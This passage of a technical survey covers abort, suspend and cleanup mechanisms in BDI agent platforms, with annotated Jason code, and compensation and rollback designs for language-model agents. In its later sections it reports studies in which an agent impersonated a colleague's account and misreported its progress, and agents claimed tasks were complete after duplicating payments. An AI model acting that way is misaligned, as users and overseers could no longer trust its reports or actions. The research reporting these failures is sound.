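The kitchen robot's cleanup goal covers every object in the room. If someone cancels the onion task while butter is softening on the counter for a cake, the robot will put the butter in the fridge. CALO could make a similar mistake if Alice had planned to visit a client on the same trip. Aborting the conference goal would cancel the flight, even though the client visit still depended on it.

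The abort procedures examine only the tree below the aborted goal, so they don't detect that another intention is using the same flight. Harland and colleagues also give aborts and suspensions precedence over the agent's normal deliberation, so the cleanup may run before the agent has considered the conflict. One precaution is to record which goals use each booking and cancel it only when none of them still needs it. Another is to check the in-conditions of the agent's other plans before each cleanup step, though this helps only if the programmer has stated what those plans rely on.

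### In defence of the assumptions

Harland and colleagues concede that their assumptions about cleanup don't reflect "the full complexity of reality", but defend them as pragmatic for the agent's execution cycle. If an agent could abort its cleanup, each abort method would need its own abort method, and the agent would have to track several layers of unfinished cleanup. The bottom-up order also depends on every method ending. Harland and colleagues point out that Chessell's group makes a similar assumption for business transactions.

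This defence is convincing if the assumptions are requirements for programmers to meet. A method with a time limit and a final step that can't fail will end and count as successful under the semantics, even if Alice has to finish the cleanup. The execution cycle stays simple, and the programmer decides how much effort each piece of cleanup deserves.

The assumption that nothing interrupts cleanup is harder to meet for a robot. An abort method that drives the robot back to its base may take five minutes, and the agent must be able to stop the drive if somebody steps in front of the robot. The abort method therefore needs its own abort condition and abort method, and so on. Dennis and Fisher end this sequence by giving the stop command no abort condition, which is reasonable for a command that should take half a second, although somebody has to cut the power if the motors keep running.

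## What BDI platforms provide

Harland and colleagues wrote their translation so that existing platforms could adopt it, but none of the platforms they compared had all the mechanisms. A programmer therefore has to build some of the cleanup from the commands the platform offers. Jason offers the most commands for this.

### Failed plans in Jason

Jason is an interpreter for a variant of AgentSpeak, a language Rao proposed in 1996. A Jason plan has the form `+!g : c <- body.`, meaning the agent may run the body to achieve the goal g if the precondition c holds. A goal-deletion plan is the cleanup plan that responds to the event `-!g` after a failure. Rao had already included such events in AgentSpeak's syntax but never explained what they meant.

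*Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) formally defines how Jason's goal-deletion plans work. Each intention is in one of three sets: those ready to run, those waiting for a plan, and those waiting for the result of an action. If an action succeeds, the intention returns to the ready set. If an action fails in a plan for goal g, the agent adds the pair ⟨−!g, i⟩ to its events, where i is the whole intention. The agent then puts the goal-deletion plan on top of the failed plan in the intention's stack.

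Under the 2010 rules, the agent discards the whole intention if the program has no goal-deletion plan for the event or if that plan fails. A failed cleanup could therefore prevent all the cleanup above it in the goal–plan tree. According to Jason's FAQ, version 2.5, released in June 2020 (Jason, 2024), changed this. A failure in a goal-deletion plan now moves up the tree until it reaches a goal with its own goal-deletion plan, and the agent discards the intention only if no such goal exists.

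The failure event also has annotations that help the programmer find out how far the plan got. They include the type of error, the step that failed and its line number.

### Jason's commands for stopping a goal

Jason has several built-in commands, which it calls internal actions, for stopping a goal G:

| Command | Effect | Event for cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| `.drop_intention(G)` | deletes every intention that includes a plan for G | none |
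| `.drop_desire(G)` | does the same, and deletes requests for G that have no plan yet | none |
| `.succeed_goal(G)` | ends the work on G, and the parent plan continues | none |
| `.fail_goal(G)` | treats G as failed | a goal deletion |
| `.suspend(G)` | stops every intention that is pursuing G | a notification |
| `.resume(G)` | lets those intentions continue | a notification |

Dropping an intention can delete more than the programmer intended. Suppose submitting the paper is part of a larger goal of attending the conference. If CALO drops the intention for Obtain Clearance, it also loses the goals of submitting the paper and attending the conference, because all three are in the same stack.

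`.succeed_goal` is suitable when Alice's company changes its policy and she no longer needs to ask for clearance. CALO can go on to the next step, but the manager still has the request unless the programmer adds a step to withdraw it.

The sources disagree about which goal's failure event `.fail_goal` generates. According to *Class fail_goal*, a page of Jason's current documentation, the command generates `-!G`, the event for G itself. Under Bordini and Hübner's rule, and in lecture slides from the University of Liverpool, it instead generates the event for the goal whose plan asked for G. If CALO fails the clearance goal, it might therefore run the clearance cleanup or go straight to the submission cleanup. Cleanup that works in both cases is safest.

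### The clearance request in Jason

The program below does this for the manuscript example. It uses the earlier abbreviations, with P for the paper and M for the manager. It leaves out the plans for `apn`, `twa`, `hps` and `cpn`, and the tracking of Alice's writing.

```
 1  +!sms(P) <- !apn(P); !twa(P); !oc(P); !hps(P).
 2  -!sms(P) <- !ccr(P); !cpn(P).

 3  +!oc(P) <- !scr(P);
 4             .wait(response(P, _));
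 5             ?response(P, R);
 6             R == yes;
 7             +clear(P).
 8  -!oc(P) <- !ccr(P); .fail.

 9  +!scr(P) : manager(M)
10     <- +requested(P, M);
11        .send(M, tell, clearance_request(P)).

12  +!ccr(P) : requested(P, M) & not response(P, _)
13     <- .send(M, tell, withdrawal(P));
14        -requested(P, M).
15  +!ccr(P).

16  +cancelled(P) <- .fail_goal(sms(P)).
```

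- **Line 1** is the plan for the submission, with its steps in order.
- **Line 2** is the cleanup for the submission. CALO withdraws any open request and then cancels the paper number.
- **Line 3** begins the plan for clearance by sending the request.
- **Line 4** makes CALO wait until it has a response of any kind.
- **Lines 5 and 6** look up the response and test whether it is positive. A refusal makes line 6 fail.
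- **Line 7** records that the paper is clear.
- **Line 8** is the cleanup for clearance. CALO withdraws any open request and then fails on purpose.
- **Line 9** finds out who the manager is.
- **Line 10** records the request before CALO sends it. If Alice cancels between lines 10 and 11, CALO withdraws a request that the manager never received, which does no harm. With the two lines the other way round, it could leave a real request open.
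- **Line 11** sends the request.
- **Line 12** allows a withdrawal only if CALO has made a request and has no response yet.
- **Line 13** tells the manager that Alice no longer needs a decision.
- **Line 14** deletes the record, so CALO won't withdraw the same request twice.
- **Line 15** does nothing, so `!ccr(P)` succeeds even when there is no request to withdraw.
- **Line 16** makes the submission fail when Alice cancels it.

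The deliberate `.fail` in line 8 is easy to forget, but without it CALO would respond to the manager's refusal by going on to `!hps(P)` and submitting the paper anyway. This is because the intention continues after a goal-deletion plan finishes, as if the agent had achieved the goal (Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl, *Multiagent Systems*, 2014). Jason's FAQ still quotes an older passage from the manual in which an empty goal-deletion plan makes the agent try the goal again. A programmer who wants another attempt should request it explicitly with `!oc(P)` in the cleanup plan.

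Suppose Alice cancels while the manager is considering the request. CALO fails the submission, which generates `-!sms(P)`, and line 2 withdraws the request and cancels the number. Line 8 doesn't run, because `.fail_goal` has no equivalent of the bottom-up abort procedure, so line 2 has to withdraw the request itself.

The programmer can also set a time limit, such as one week, by writing the subgoal in line 1 as `!oc(P)[hard_deadline(604800000)]`, where the number is in milliseconds. If the manager hasn't answered by then, Jason generates a failure event and CALO withdraws the request.

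### Dropping the intention instead

Suppose the programmer writes line 16 like this:

`+cancelled(P) <- .drop_intention(sms(P)).`

According to Jason's *Class drop_intention*, this command produces no event. CALO deletes the intention without running line 2 or line 8. The manager still has the request, and the registry still lists the number. If the manager approves the paper a week later, CALO adds the response to its beliefs, but no plan uses it.

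CALO does still believe `requested(P, M)`, since dropping an intention doesn't change an agent's beliefs. The programmer can therefore do the cleanup by hand:

`+cancelled(P) <- .drop_intention(sms(P)); !ccr(P); !cpn(P).`

In this small program, the result is the same as failing the goal. In a larger one, where several plans might drop the submission, a goal-deletion plan lets the programmer write the extra steps once instead of repeating them in each plan.

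In Jason, `.drop_intention` drops the goal, and the programmer has to invoke any cleanup manually. Harland and colleagues describe aborting a goal in Jason this way, but with `.fail_goal`, Jason starts the cleanup that the programmer has written as a goal-deletion plan. Goal-deletion plans can therefore serve as abort methods, although a plan that needs to treat aborts and failures differently has to check a belief such as `cancelled(P)`.

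### Putting the paper on hold in Jason

Jason has no suspend or resume methods as such, but two plans can do the same job when Alice puts the paper on hold during the wait for clearance:

```
+on_hold(P) <- .suspend(sms(P)); !ccr(P).
-on_hold(P) <- !scr(P); .resume(sms(P)).
```

The first plan stops the submission before withdrawing the request, so CALO can't take another step in the meantime. The second sends a new request before the submission continues. If Alice might also put the paper on hold at other times, the second plan should check that she still needs clearance.

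These plans run only when somebody changes the belief `on_hold(P)`. If another part of the program calls `.suspend` directly, the manager hears nothing. Since version 1.3.3, released in July 2010, Jason has also generated a meta-event whenever a goal changes state, and a plan can respond to it:

`^!oc(P)[state(suspended)] <- !ccr(P).`

A programmer who uses this as a suspend method should test the reason for the suspension, which the meta-event includes. According to the release notes, a goal also counts as suspended while it waits because of `.wait` or an external action. Without this test, CALO would withdraw its request as soon as it began waiting for the answer in line 4.

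Resume methods are harder to write this way. Jason generates the meta-event when the goal resumes, and the documentation describes no mechanism that delays the goal until the agent has finished responding to the event. A step that must finish before the goal continues, such as logging in to a website, should go before the call to `.resume`.

### Jadex

Jadex, a platform for writing BDI agents in Java, suspends goals automatically. An adopted goal is in the option, active or suspended state. Each goal can have a context condition, and Jadex suspends the goal while this condition is false. For example, the context condition of Alice's conference trip might be that the government considers the destination safe.

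According to Thangarajah and colleagues, Jadex ends all of a goal's plans and subgoals when it suspends the goal. Once the context is true again, the goal becomes an option, which the agent can activate when it chooses. The agent never returns to an outdated plan or an expired web session, but it may repeat work. If CALO had already booked a flight when the travel advice changed, a new plan for the trip could book another unless it first checked for existing bookings.

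Harland and colleagues object that an agent may have other reasons for suspending a goal. A programmer can handle some of these by adding a belief to the context condition, for example that Alice has not put the trip on hold.

Plans in Jadex can have three methods that run when they end, one each for success, failure and an abort. A plan for obtaining clearance might look like this, with the details of the messages left out:

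```java
public class ClearancePlan extends Plan {
    public void body()    { sendRequest(); awaitResponse(); }
    public void aborted() { withdrawRequest(); }
}
```

Plans can also have an in-condition, which Jadex calls a context condition. *Chapter 8. Plans*, in the Jadex 0.96 guide, explains that the agent aborts the plan if this condition becomes false, and that the plan then counts as failed. When a goal fails, Jadex raises a Java exception, and the programmer can catch it and try again.

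Jadex and Jason also let agents clean up before they shut down. In June 2007, Jadex 0.96 introduced end states in which an agent can carry out final actions (Braubach and Pokahr, 2013, *Jadex BDI Agent System / News*). In Jason, `.stopMAS(2000)` gives all agents two seconds' warning, and each can respond to the event `+jag_shutting_down(T)`. Two seconds would be long enough for CALO to withdraw a request, but not to wait for an acknowledgement.

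### JACK, SPARK and JAM

JACK, a commercial platform from Agent Oriented Software, lets a programmer attach a failure method to each plan. In an example from Harland and colleagues, a clearance plan fails because of a legal problem, and its failure method cancels the travel Alice has already booked. JACK has no separate method for aborts, so if Alice changed her mind about the trip, the programmer would need another way to cancel the bookings.

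According to Harland and colleagues' comparison of BDI platforms, SPARK, from the research institute SRI International, is the only one with both failure and abort methods. It also has meta-level procedures, which determine how the agent manages its own goals and plans. A programmer can use them to specify what happens when a failure method fails. If the mail server rejected CALO's withdrawal message, for example, a meta-level procedure could have CALO try again later. According to the same comparison, SPARK does not support suspension.

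JAM suspends a goal when a more important one becomes applicable. After finishing the more important goal, the agent rechecks the suspended goal's context. If the context still holds, the agent continues from where it stopped. If not, it treats the goal as failed and drops it. For example, if the context of the conference registration required an active web session, and the session expired during an interruption, CALO would drop the registration under JAM's approach, because JAM has no resume method that could log in again. Thangarajah and colleagues' default lets the agent look for another plan before giving up.

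### GORITE and GOAL

GORITE, another Java platform, has a more detailed set of goal states. A goal can be passed, failed, stopped, blocked or cancelled, and Harland and colleagues equate blocking with suspending and cancelling with aborting. A plan usually sets the state of its top-level goal by returning a value, as in `return Goal.States.STOPPED;`, and the programmer can put cleanup code just before that line. This works when the plan stops itself, but GORITE has no cleanup method to run when something outside the plan stops it.

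GOAL has the least support for stopping partway. An agent can drop a goal, but GOAL has no cleanup methods and no way to suspend or resume goals. For the agent to withdraw a clearance request, the programmer would have to write the withdrawal separately and make sure the agent takes it on whenever it drops the original goal.

A lack of theory doesn't explain these gaps. Bordini and Hübner describe GOAL as having a very strong formal basis and place JACK and Jadex among the languages with more industrial use. They see Jason as a compromise between these two kinds of language.

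### The 2017 comparison

Harland and colleagues summarise six of these platforms in a table, leaving out JAM. It credits all six with dropping, failing and aborting goals, and none with suspend or resume methods. The platforms differ in the other features:

| Platform | Failure method | Abort method | Suspend and resume | What the other evidence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL | no | no | no | the article's text denies that GOAL can abort goals, as distinct from dropping them |
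| GORITE | no | no | yes | the programmer can put cleanup before a plan's return value |
| JACK | yes | no | no | none |
| Jadex | no | no | yes | plans have methods for both failures and aborts |
| Jason | yes | no | yes | `.fail_goal` starts cleanup, and meta-events report suspensions |
| SPARK | yes | yes | no | meta-level procedures can deal with failed cleanup |

The entries for Jadex are wrong. Harland and colleagues explain in the same article that Jadex plans have passed, failed and aborted methods, which a programmer can override to clean up. The abort method is still in version 4.0, where *Class TestAbortPlan* documents it as "Called when the plan is aborted". Harland and colleagues may have meant that Jadex goals have no such methods, but their own cleanup methods also belong to plans, so by that standard their entry would also have to be "no".

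The entry for Jason is correct if an abort method must be separate from the failure method, but it understates what a programmer can do, because one goal-deletion plan can handle both aborts and failures. Similarly, Jason doesn't attach suspend and resume methods to plans or run them from the top of the tree down, but it has had the events needed to build them since 2010, five years before the article appeared online.

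Platforms with a "yes" for suspending can also handle it quite differently. Jason keeps the suspended plan and can continue it, while Jadex ends the plan and keeps only the goal. A programmer moving CALO from Jason to Jadex would have to change the cleanup for every plan that might stop partway.

### Current versions

The newest version in Jason's release notes is 3.3, from February 2024. It runs on Java 21 and uses lightweight threads, so one program can run thousands of agents. The current documentation covers all the commands in the program above. Jason's *Class suspend* describes the notification that a suspension generates, and *Class suspended* describes a command that checks whether a goal is suspended and why.

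Jadex's developers rebuilt its BDI part around ordinary Java and annotations for release 2.4 in December 2013. Version 4.0 keeps the option, active and suspended goal states, and Jadex's *IGoal.GoalLifecycleState* also lists a "dropping" state before "dropped". The next generation, Jadex V, was still in testing in May 2025, when Maven Central listed *jadex-v* as 5.0-alpha6. The Jadex documentation site covers version 3.0.117 and labels its BDI guide "currently outdated", so a programmer should test when `aborted()` runs before relying on it.

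The JACK manuals on Agent Oriented Software's website are much older. The *JACK Intelligent Agents Agent Manual* (2005) covers release 5.3, and the *JACK Intelligent Agents Graphical Plan Editor Manual* (2010) covers release 5.5. The company posted both in August 2022, so it was still supplying documentation then, but it may not have been developing the platform. The descriptions of SPARK, GORITE and GOAL above are as old as Harland and colleagues' article, and the description of JAM dates from 2008, so newer versions may differ.

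## Compensation and rollback in agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model usually has no plan library. The model reads the task, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next call, a loop known as ReAct ("reason and act"). If engineers rebuilt CALO this way, it would have no SMSPLAN to attach an abort method to. To write the cleanup in advance, a developer would have to anticipate every sequence of calls the model might choose.

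The model could work out the cleanup itself, but it may not notice there is anything to clean up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the account still had the wrong name. Few designs can undo such changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

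### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, move most of the cleanup out of the model. RAC, the WSO2 recovery tool mentioned earlier, sits between an agent and its tools, so developers can add it to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. It works as follows:

1. It logs the start of every tool call, then the result or the error.
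2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC tries the call again, with pauses between attempts.
3. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
4. If the alternative fails too, RAC goes back through the log from the latest call to the earliest and runs a compensating call for each.
5. It adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the text that the agent's model reads, and the model continues from there.

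Suppose CALO books Alice's flight and hotel, then finds that the conference is full. If RAC finds no other way to register her, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, as in a saga. The model is then informed that the trip could not be arranged and that both bookings were cancelled, so it doesn't have to plan the cancellations itself.

To find a compensation, RAC first looks for a declared pair of tools. The developer of a booking tool can declare one by adding the annotation `"x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"` to the tool's description in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call tools. Every agent that uses the tool can then find the pair. An agent's developer can also list pairs when creating the agent. If nobody has declared a pair, RAC asks a language model to suggest one. It may also need a model to work out the compensating tool's inputs,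 such as the confirmation number that the airline returned with the booking.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this rule with the example of a print command, which has no opposite. If RAC raised an error for every such tool, it would interrupt a lot of harmless work. But an email to a manager has no exact opposite either, so RAC could leave Alice's clearance request open without reporting a problem.

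RAC also rolls back everything. It has no equivalent of the scopes in StAC or the subtrees of a goal–plan tree, so it can't cancel the hotel and keep the flight. The model can cancel the hotel by calling the tool directly, but the log would still list the original booking as completed. Under the published pseudocode, a later rollback would try to cancel the same hotel again. The pseudocode also stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user, so if the hotel's website were down, CALO would not go on to cancel the flight.

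### How well RAC recovered

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain ReAct agent, the same agent with recovery instructions added to its prompt, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAC had to find its own compensation pairs, except in a variant for which the researchers supplied them.

The first tests used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which an agent can also succeed by handing a problem to a person. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for the plain agent. SagaLLM's success rates were within two percentage points of RAC's, but in telecom it completed only 2% of the tasks itself and handed over most of the rest. RAC completed 99% of the telecom tasks itself, using 176,000 tokens per task compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

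The prompts for five planning problems from another benchmark, REALM-Bench, described the possible failures in advance. The plain agent solved all five in every run, so these problems are a better test of each method's overhead than of its ability to clean up. RAC took 14 to 32 seconds per problem, and SagaLLM took 106 to 646.

The researchers then added three problems with failures that the prompt did not mention. Each system had three attempts at each:

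| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last problem is the best test of compensation because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC did better than the other systems, but it ran 15 compensations when two would have been enough, which suggests that the agent booked and cancelled flights several times. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed this problem in all three attempts. They attribute the drop in some results to hallucination. With GPT-5.4, the plain agent also solved the problem that involves permanent breakdowns every time.

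With three attempts per problem, a difference of one success means little. The SagaLLM results also come from a version that Perera and colleagues had to repair, because the published code failed and its developers didn't reply. The tests do support the narrower conclusion that an agent can recover from unexpected failures with modest overhead if a separate program keeps the log and runs the reversal. They don't show that multi-step reversals are reliable.

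### Compensation planned in advance

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) also builds on the saga, but applies it to teams of language-model agents. One agent might book a flight and another a hotel, and if the flight is cancelled, the agents may lose track of the hotel booking. SagaLLM therefore pairs each operation with a compensating one. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM creates these compensations when it builds the workflow, before any agent acts.

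A model might lose track of information in its context during a long task, so SagaLLM stores three kinds of information outside it. The application state includes the bookings themselves. The operation state is a log that includes the model's reasons for each decision. The dependency state is a graph in which an arrow from one operation to another means the second relies on the first, under a stated condition. When something fails, SagaLLM follows the arrows to determine which operations it must compensate or replan.

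Unlike RAC, SagaLLM could use the graph for selective cleanup. For example, if the conference moves, it could change Alice's hotel but keep her flight. This requires SagaLLM to identify the dependencies correctly, and Perera and colleagues point out that it relies on a language model to write the workflow's code, choose the compensations and find their inputs.

Planning in advance also works badly when failures are unexpected. In one test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM planned the permanent-breakdown problem ten times, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real bookings, each compensation could have carried a cancellation fee.

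### Reversibility classes

RAC and SagaLLM deal with an action's effects after something has gone wrong. An agent can also check beforehand whether it could undo an action, and ask a person if it couldn't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for this purpose. The examples here use CALO:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | no effect on the outside world | look up flight prices | act |
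| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | edit a private file after saving a copy | act, then notify |
| R2 | a known further action makes up for the effect at a limited cost | book a hotel with a fixed cancellation fee | ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | recovery needs a person or an open-ended effort | change who can open a folder | ask each time |
| R4 | nobody can reverse the effect or make up for it | publish the abstract | never act alone |

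R1 requires that the agent have a full record of the earlier state and permission to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or used the changed version. A saved copy is therefore not enough if CALO has already published the file. A tool's class can depend on its inputs. By default, the system treats a tool it doesn't recognise as R4, whereas RAC does the opposite and treats a tool without a known compensation as harmless.

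The difference could affect many tools. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, and 203 of them change something. Only 49 of those are in R1 or R2, where the agent can undo the effect or compensate for it at a known cost. The other 154 are in R3 or R4.

Those labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with AI assistance, reached a rating for 148 and agreed with the draft in 75 cases. In 67 of the remaining cases, his rating was more cautious than the draft. Much of the disagreement came from unclear boundaries, such as whether an incidental notification counts as disclosure. MCP's existing hints can't replace the labels, because they can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but not as having a compensation.

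The experiments with undoing changes are more conclusive. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

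A similar problem arose in Git, a system that records successive versions of files. The usual command for undoing the latest commit, or saved version, removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. In a database, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it, so undoing the agent's work by deleting the table also destroyed the colleague's row. The database was then back in its original state, so a test that only compared the states before and after would have counted this as a perfect reversal.

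The classes don't reduce the number of requests for approval that a person has to answer. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and counted 1,904 such requests, about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have produced 1,895. *Planarian* (2026) builds the check into the connection between agent and service, where a program rewrites each of the agent's requests into a form that it can compensate, or rejects the request if it can't.

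### Restoring the agent and repairing the world

Many tools for building agents can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, including the conversation so far. After a crash or a mistake, the agent returns to the checkpoint and tries again. This restores the agent's state but does not undo its actions on outside services. Suppose CALO crashes after paying Alice's €500 conference fee, and the system restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. CALO then has no record of the payment, even though the organisers have received it.

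Ordinary programs can repeat a request safely if they send the same reference number each time, because the server recognises the second copy. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* why this precaution can fail for agents built on language models. After a restore, the model writes the request again and may make up a new reference number or change the wording. The server then treats the request as new, and Alice pays €1,000.

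In their test with a simulated bank, all ten restores after a completed transfer led to a second payment, while ten runs without a restore produced none. They also found reports of repeated or stale tool effects in 12 widely used agent frameworks. They propose logging each irreversible call and having a language model compare any new call with the log. If CALO tried to pay the same fee again, it would receive the stored receipt instead of making a second payment. They had not yet tested this remedy.

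An agent can also send a payment twice without a restore if the first request times out. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. When the payment had gone through and only the reply was missing, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found no payment and sent another.

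Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Suppose CALO's payment request times out. The request may be lost or only delayed, and CALO can't tell which until a delayed request arrives, because it sees no payment in either case. To be sure of paying if the request is lost, CALO must send another within some time T, so it will also send another if the first is only delayed. If the delay is longer than T plus the time a new payment takes to appear in the records, both payments go through.

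A service can prevent the duplicate by accepting an idempotency key, a reference that it will act on only once. When every service in Li's simulation accepted such keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out at first or changed it when they retried. A developer should therefore store the key somewhere that a restore doesn't affect. Users can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because agents described the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained one.

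An agent's own log is not enough to prevent duplicate actions without help from the service. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on tasks in which the action succeeded but the reply went missing. Agents that just tried again caused duplicates in 53% of trials, and agents with a local log but no way to query the service caused them in 52%. On the three tasks where the service recognised repeated idempotency keys, agents that sent keys caused no duplicates.

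RAC has the same weakness. It can log that a flight booking timed out, but the log doesn't show whether the airline accepted the booking. RAC may book a second seat when it retries. Because its rollback covers only completed calls, it could also leave the first booking in place.

### Rolling back the environment as well

A restored agent may repeat its mistake, because it has lost whatever it learned from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the state of its environment before every action. When a reviewing model flags the current attempt as going badly, the system restores both to the latest checkpoint before the obstacle arose, but keeps separate notes on the failed attempt.

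The notes contain facts about the environment, earlier milestones and the reason for the failure. They leave out the agent's current situation, since the rollback changes it. For example, an agent in a simulated laboratory can remember that a cupboard contains a thermometer, but after a rollback it shouldn't assume it is still holding the thermometer.

Yu and colleagues tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, with the model DeepSeek-V3:

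| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 67.9% |
| Notes without rollback | 70.5% |
| Rollback without notes | 69.4% |
| Rollback with notes | 76.8% |

The full method averaged fewer than one rollback per task and had the highest success rate in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

The method needs an environment that the system can reset. A simulation allows this, and for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, the researchers also restored the files in the agent's workspace. But restoring a checkpoint cannot remove a request from a manager's inbox. If CALO used the method while obtaining clearance and returned to a point before it sent the request, its context would be wrong. The notes would have to include every outside effect that the rollback did not reverse.

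Restoring only the agent's own state has limited value even when nothing outside the agent needs repair. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. Based on the annotations, restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. The sample can't show how often outside repairs are necessary, because in 92 of the runs no action affected a shared or third-party system.

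### Comparison with BDI abort methods

The table compares the BDI mechanisms with three of these designs:

| Design | Who writes the cleanup | What it belongs to | Order when work runs in parallel | Pausing and resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI cleanup methods | the agent's programmer | a plan | for an abort, lower plans first and separate branches in any order | suspend and resume methods |
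| RAC | a tool's or agent's developer, or a language model | a tool | latest call first, and dependent calls before those they relied on | no separate cleanup |
| SagaLLM | a language model, when it builds the workflow | an operation | reverse order, guided by a dependency graph | saved copies of the task's state |
| Rollback with notes | nobody; the system restores a saved copy | a point before each action | one line of actions at a time | return to an earlier checkpoint |

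When cleanup is attached to a tool, one declaration works for every task that uses the tool. RAC's log also covers completed subgoals, such as allocating Alice's paper number. A BDI agent would already have lost the abort methods for those subgoals. But a tool's developer doesn't know why an agent called it, so the declared cleanup can't take account of another goal that relies on the same booking.

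The goal–plan tree also shows how far an abort should spread. RAC starts its rollback when it detects an error, and the model may then look for another way to do the task, which suits a failure. If Alice cancels the trip, however, no tool has failed, so a developer has to start the rollback separately and tell the model not to try again.

Parallel work is harder to reverse when several agents share a task. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) avoids the difficulty by making outside calls one at a time and compensating them in reverse order. The order is then definite, but CALO would have to wait for each service before contacting the next. If CALO delegates the flight and the hotel to other agents, it also needs a way to tell both that the trip is cancelled. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) requires this for every branch of a delegation tree.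 Thangarajah and colleagues' `sa` condition served the same purpose inside a single BDI agent in 2007, by applying an abort order to everything below it.

An agent may also lack permission to clean up after itself. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats a compensation as a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail. CALO might have permission to book on the company's account but not to cancel. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission for its compensation.

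The biggest gap is in pausing tasks. While Alice's paper is on hold, RAC could leave both the clearance request and the paper number in place or reverse both. It has no rule for withdrawing only the request and sending it again later, which BDI suspend and resume methods can do. A checkpoint saves CALO's place in the task but does not notify the manager. Resuming can also repeat work by accident. Zheng and colleagues cite reports that LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, ran tools a second time when an agent resumed.

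An emergency halt can also leave work unfinished. OpenAI says in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Stopping output doesn't withdraw a request or release a booking, so the halt alone drops the task without cleaning up. To abort the task, a program outside the halted model would have to read a log of the job's actions and run the cleanup.
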